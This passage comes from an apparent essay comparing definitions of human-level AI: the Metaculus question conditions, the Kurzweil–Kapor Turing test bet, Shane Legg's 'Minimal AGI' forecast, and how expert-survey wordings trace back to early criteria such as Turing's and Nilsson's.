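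The details are also less clear than Mollick's count suggests. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate in five-minute games is good evidence for the first condition, although no program ever won the $25,000 prize. GPT-3 probably didn't satisfy the second condition, because it scored below 80 per cent on Winogrande, the harder set of schemas that the question gives as an example. Newer models should have little trouble with it. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Today's leading models can do SAT mathematics, but they have probably seen far more than ten exams, and developers seldom reveal enough about their training data for anyone to check. A machine could therefore fail this condition because of its training data, even if it can do the mathematics.

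AI may soon beat the Atari game too. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles, which also come without instructions. The Atari game is a different kind of challenge, though, because it is long and punishes small timing mistakes.

On the harder question, the exam and programming conditions are now easier to meet than the Turing test and the model car. The question's Turing test is much more demanding than any that machines are known to have passed. An examiner could also expose many commercial models by asking for something their makers forbid, which has nothing to do with their intelligence. Assembling the model car requires the hands and eyes that Simon thought were furthest behind. A robot's ability to sort metal brackets in a factory doesn't show that it can fit together hundreds of small parts.

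Longterm Wiki reports a median Metaculus forecast of mid-2030, with the middle half of forecasts between 2026 and 2039, but doesn't say when the figures were recorded. The median is much earlier than the survey dates, but the volunteers are forecasting something different, because a system could meet all four of the harder conditions and still be unable to hold most jobs.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

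In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that bodies and human experience shape people, and that a machine that lacked both could not keep up the imitation. His argument is similar to French's about subcognitive questions.

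The rules call for three judges, three human competitors and one machine. Each judge interviews each of the four by typed messages for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation altogether. The machine has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank at least equals that of two of the three people.

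The interviews are long, but there are only three judges. If each judge independently had a 30 per cent chance of taking the machine for a person, the figure in Turing's forecast, the machine would meet the first condition about one time in five. The ranking makes an accidental pass less likely, but a larger jury would have helped more.

The bet remains open, with three years left. Language models have won typed games of up to 15 minutes against ordinary interrogators, which counts against Kapor's argument but does not settle the bet. A determined judge with two hours would have far more time to notice a contradiction or ask about experiences the machine has not had.

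### Legg's "Minimal AGI"

On November 25, 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used the term for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

Legg's definition most resembles the early standard in *Life* magazine, a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", although it doesn't require the machine to grease a car or have a fight. Like Minsky's 1968 formula, it covers tasks that take thought, but it requires all the ones people can typically do instead of just one.

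Legg's forecast is more than twenty years earlier than the expert panel's median of 2050. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, because a typical person could not come close to the 90th percentile in every office profession. But Legg also works at a leading AI company and may expect faster progress than most of the panel. Separating the two causes would require asking Legg and the panel the same question.

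### Which early criteria survive

| Question | Closest early criterion | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 poll | None stated | None |
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | Turing test, beside other milestones | Named in the question |
| Nilsson's answer to Kruel | Employment test | His own words |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Employment test | Resemblance |
| HLMI in Grace and colleagues' surveys | Simon's "any work", divided into tasks | Resemblance to Simon; the wording cites Müller and Bostrom |
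| FAOL | Employment test, with every job required | Resemblance |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Nilsson's fraction, counted in paid tasks | Resemblance |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Employment test without physical work | Resemblance |
| Metaculus | Turing test within a task list | Named in the questions |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | Turing test | Named in the bet |
| Legg | The average human being in *Life* | Resemblance |

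Turing's test has kept its name because the name is only two words long. Nilsson's idea is now more common in expert surveys, but usually without his name. Simon had stated much of that idea 45 years before Nilsson, so most of the survey wordings could have arisen independently of both men.

### What dropped out

Common sense has almost disappeared as a named criterion. The easier Metaculus question still includes it, through the Winograd schemas, but the harder question has exams in academic subjects and programming in their place. None of the definitions of HLMI, FAOL or AGI in these surveys mentions common sense.

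Survey questions about FAOL include common sense without naming it, because they cover whole occupations, and a machine could hardly do a receptionist's job if it had to be told which facts mattered. It is less clear that questions about tasks include it, because whoever writes down a task has usually already decided what is relevant. This may be another reason why respondents expect machines to do every task so long before they can do every job. McCarthy made a similar point when he complained that programs like MYCIN succeeded only when people supplied the common sense.

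The later definitions are also about performance, whereas Michie's poll was about "intelligence", which a respondent could have understood as requiring real thought. Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to ignore aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. This instruction also rules out objections like that of the couple who refuse to see a marriage counselor because it is a machine.

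Researchers now ask separately whether machines will have minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected expert forecasts about computer systems that could have experiences, and the participants included David Chalmers, who had answered Searle with the parody about cakes. An expert can therefore predict in one survey that machines will do every job by 2050 and in the other that no machine will ever have a mind, without contradiction.
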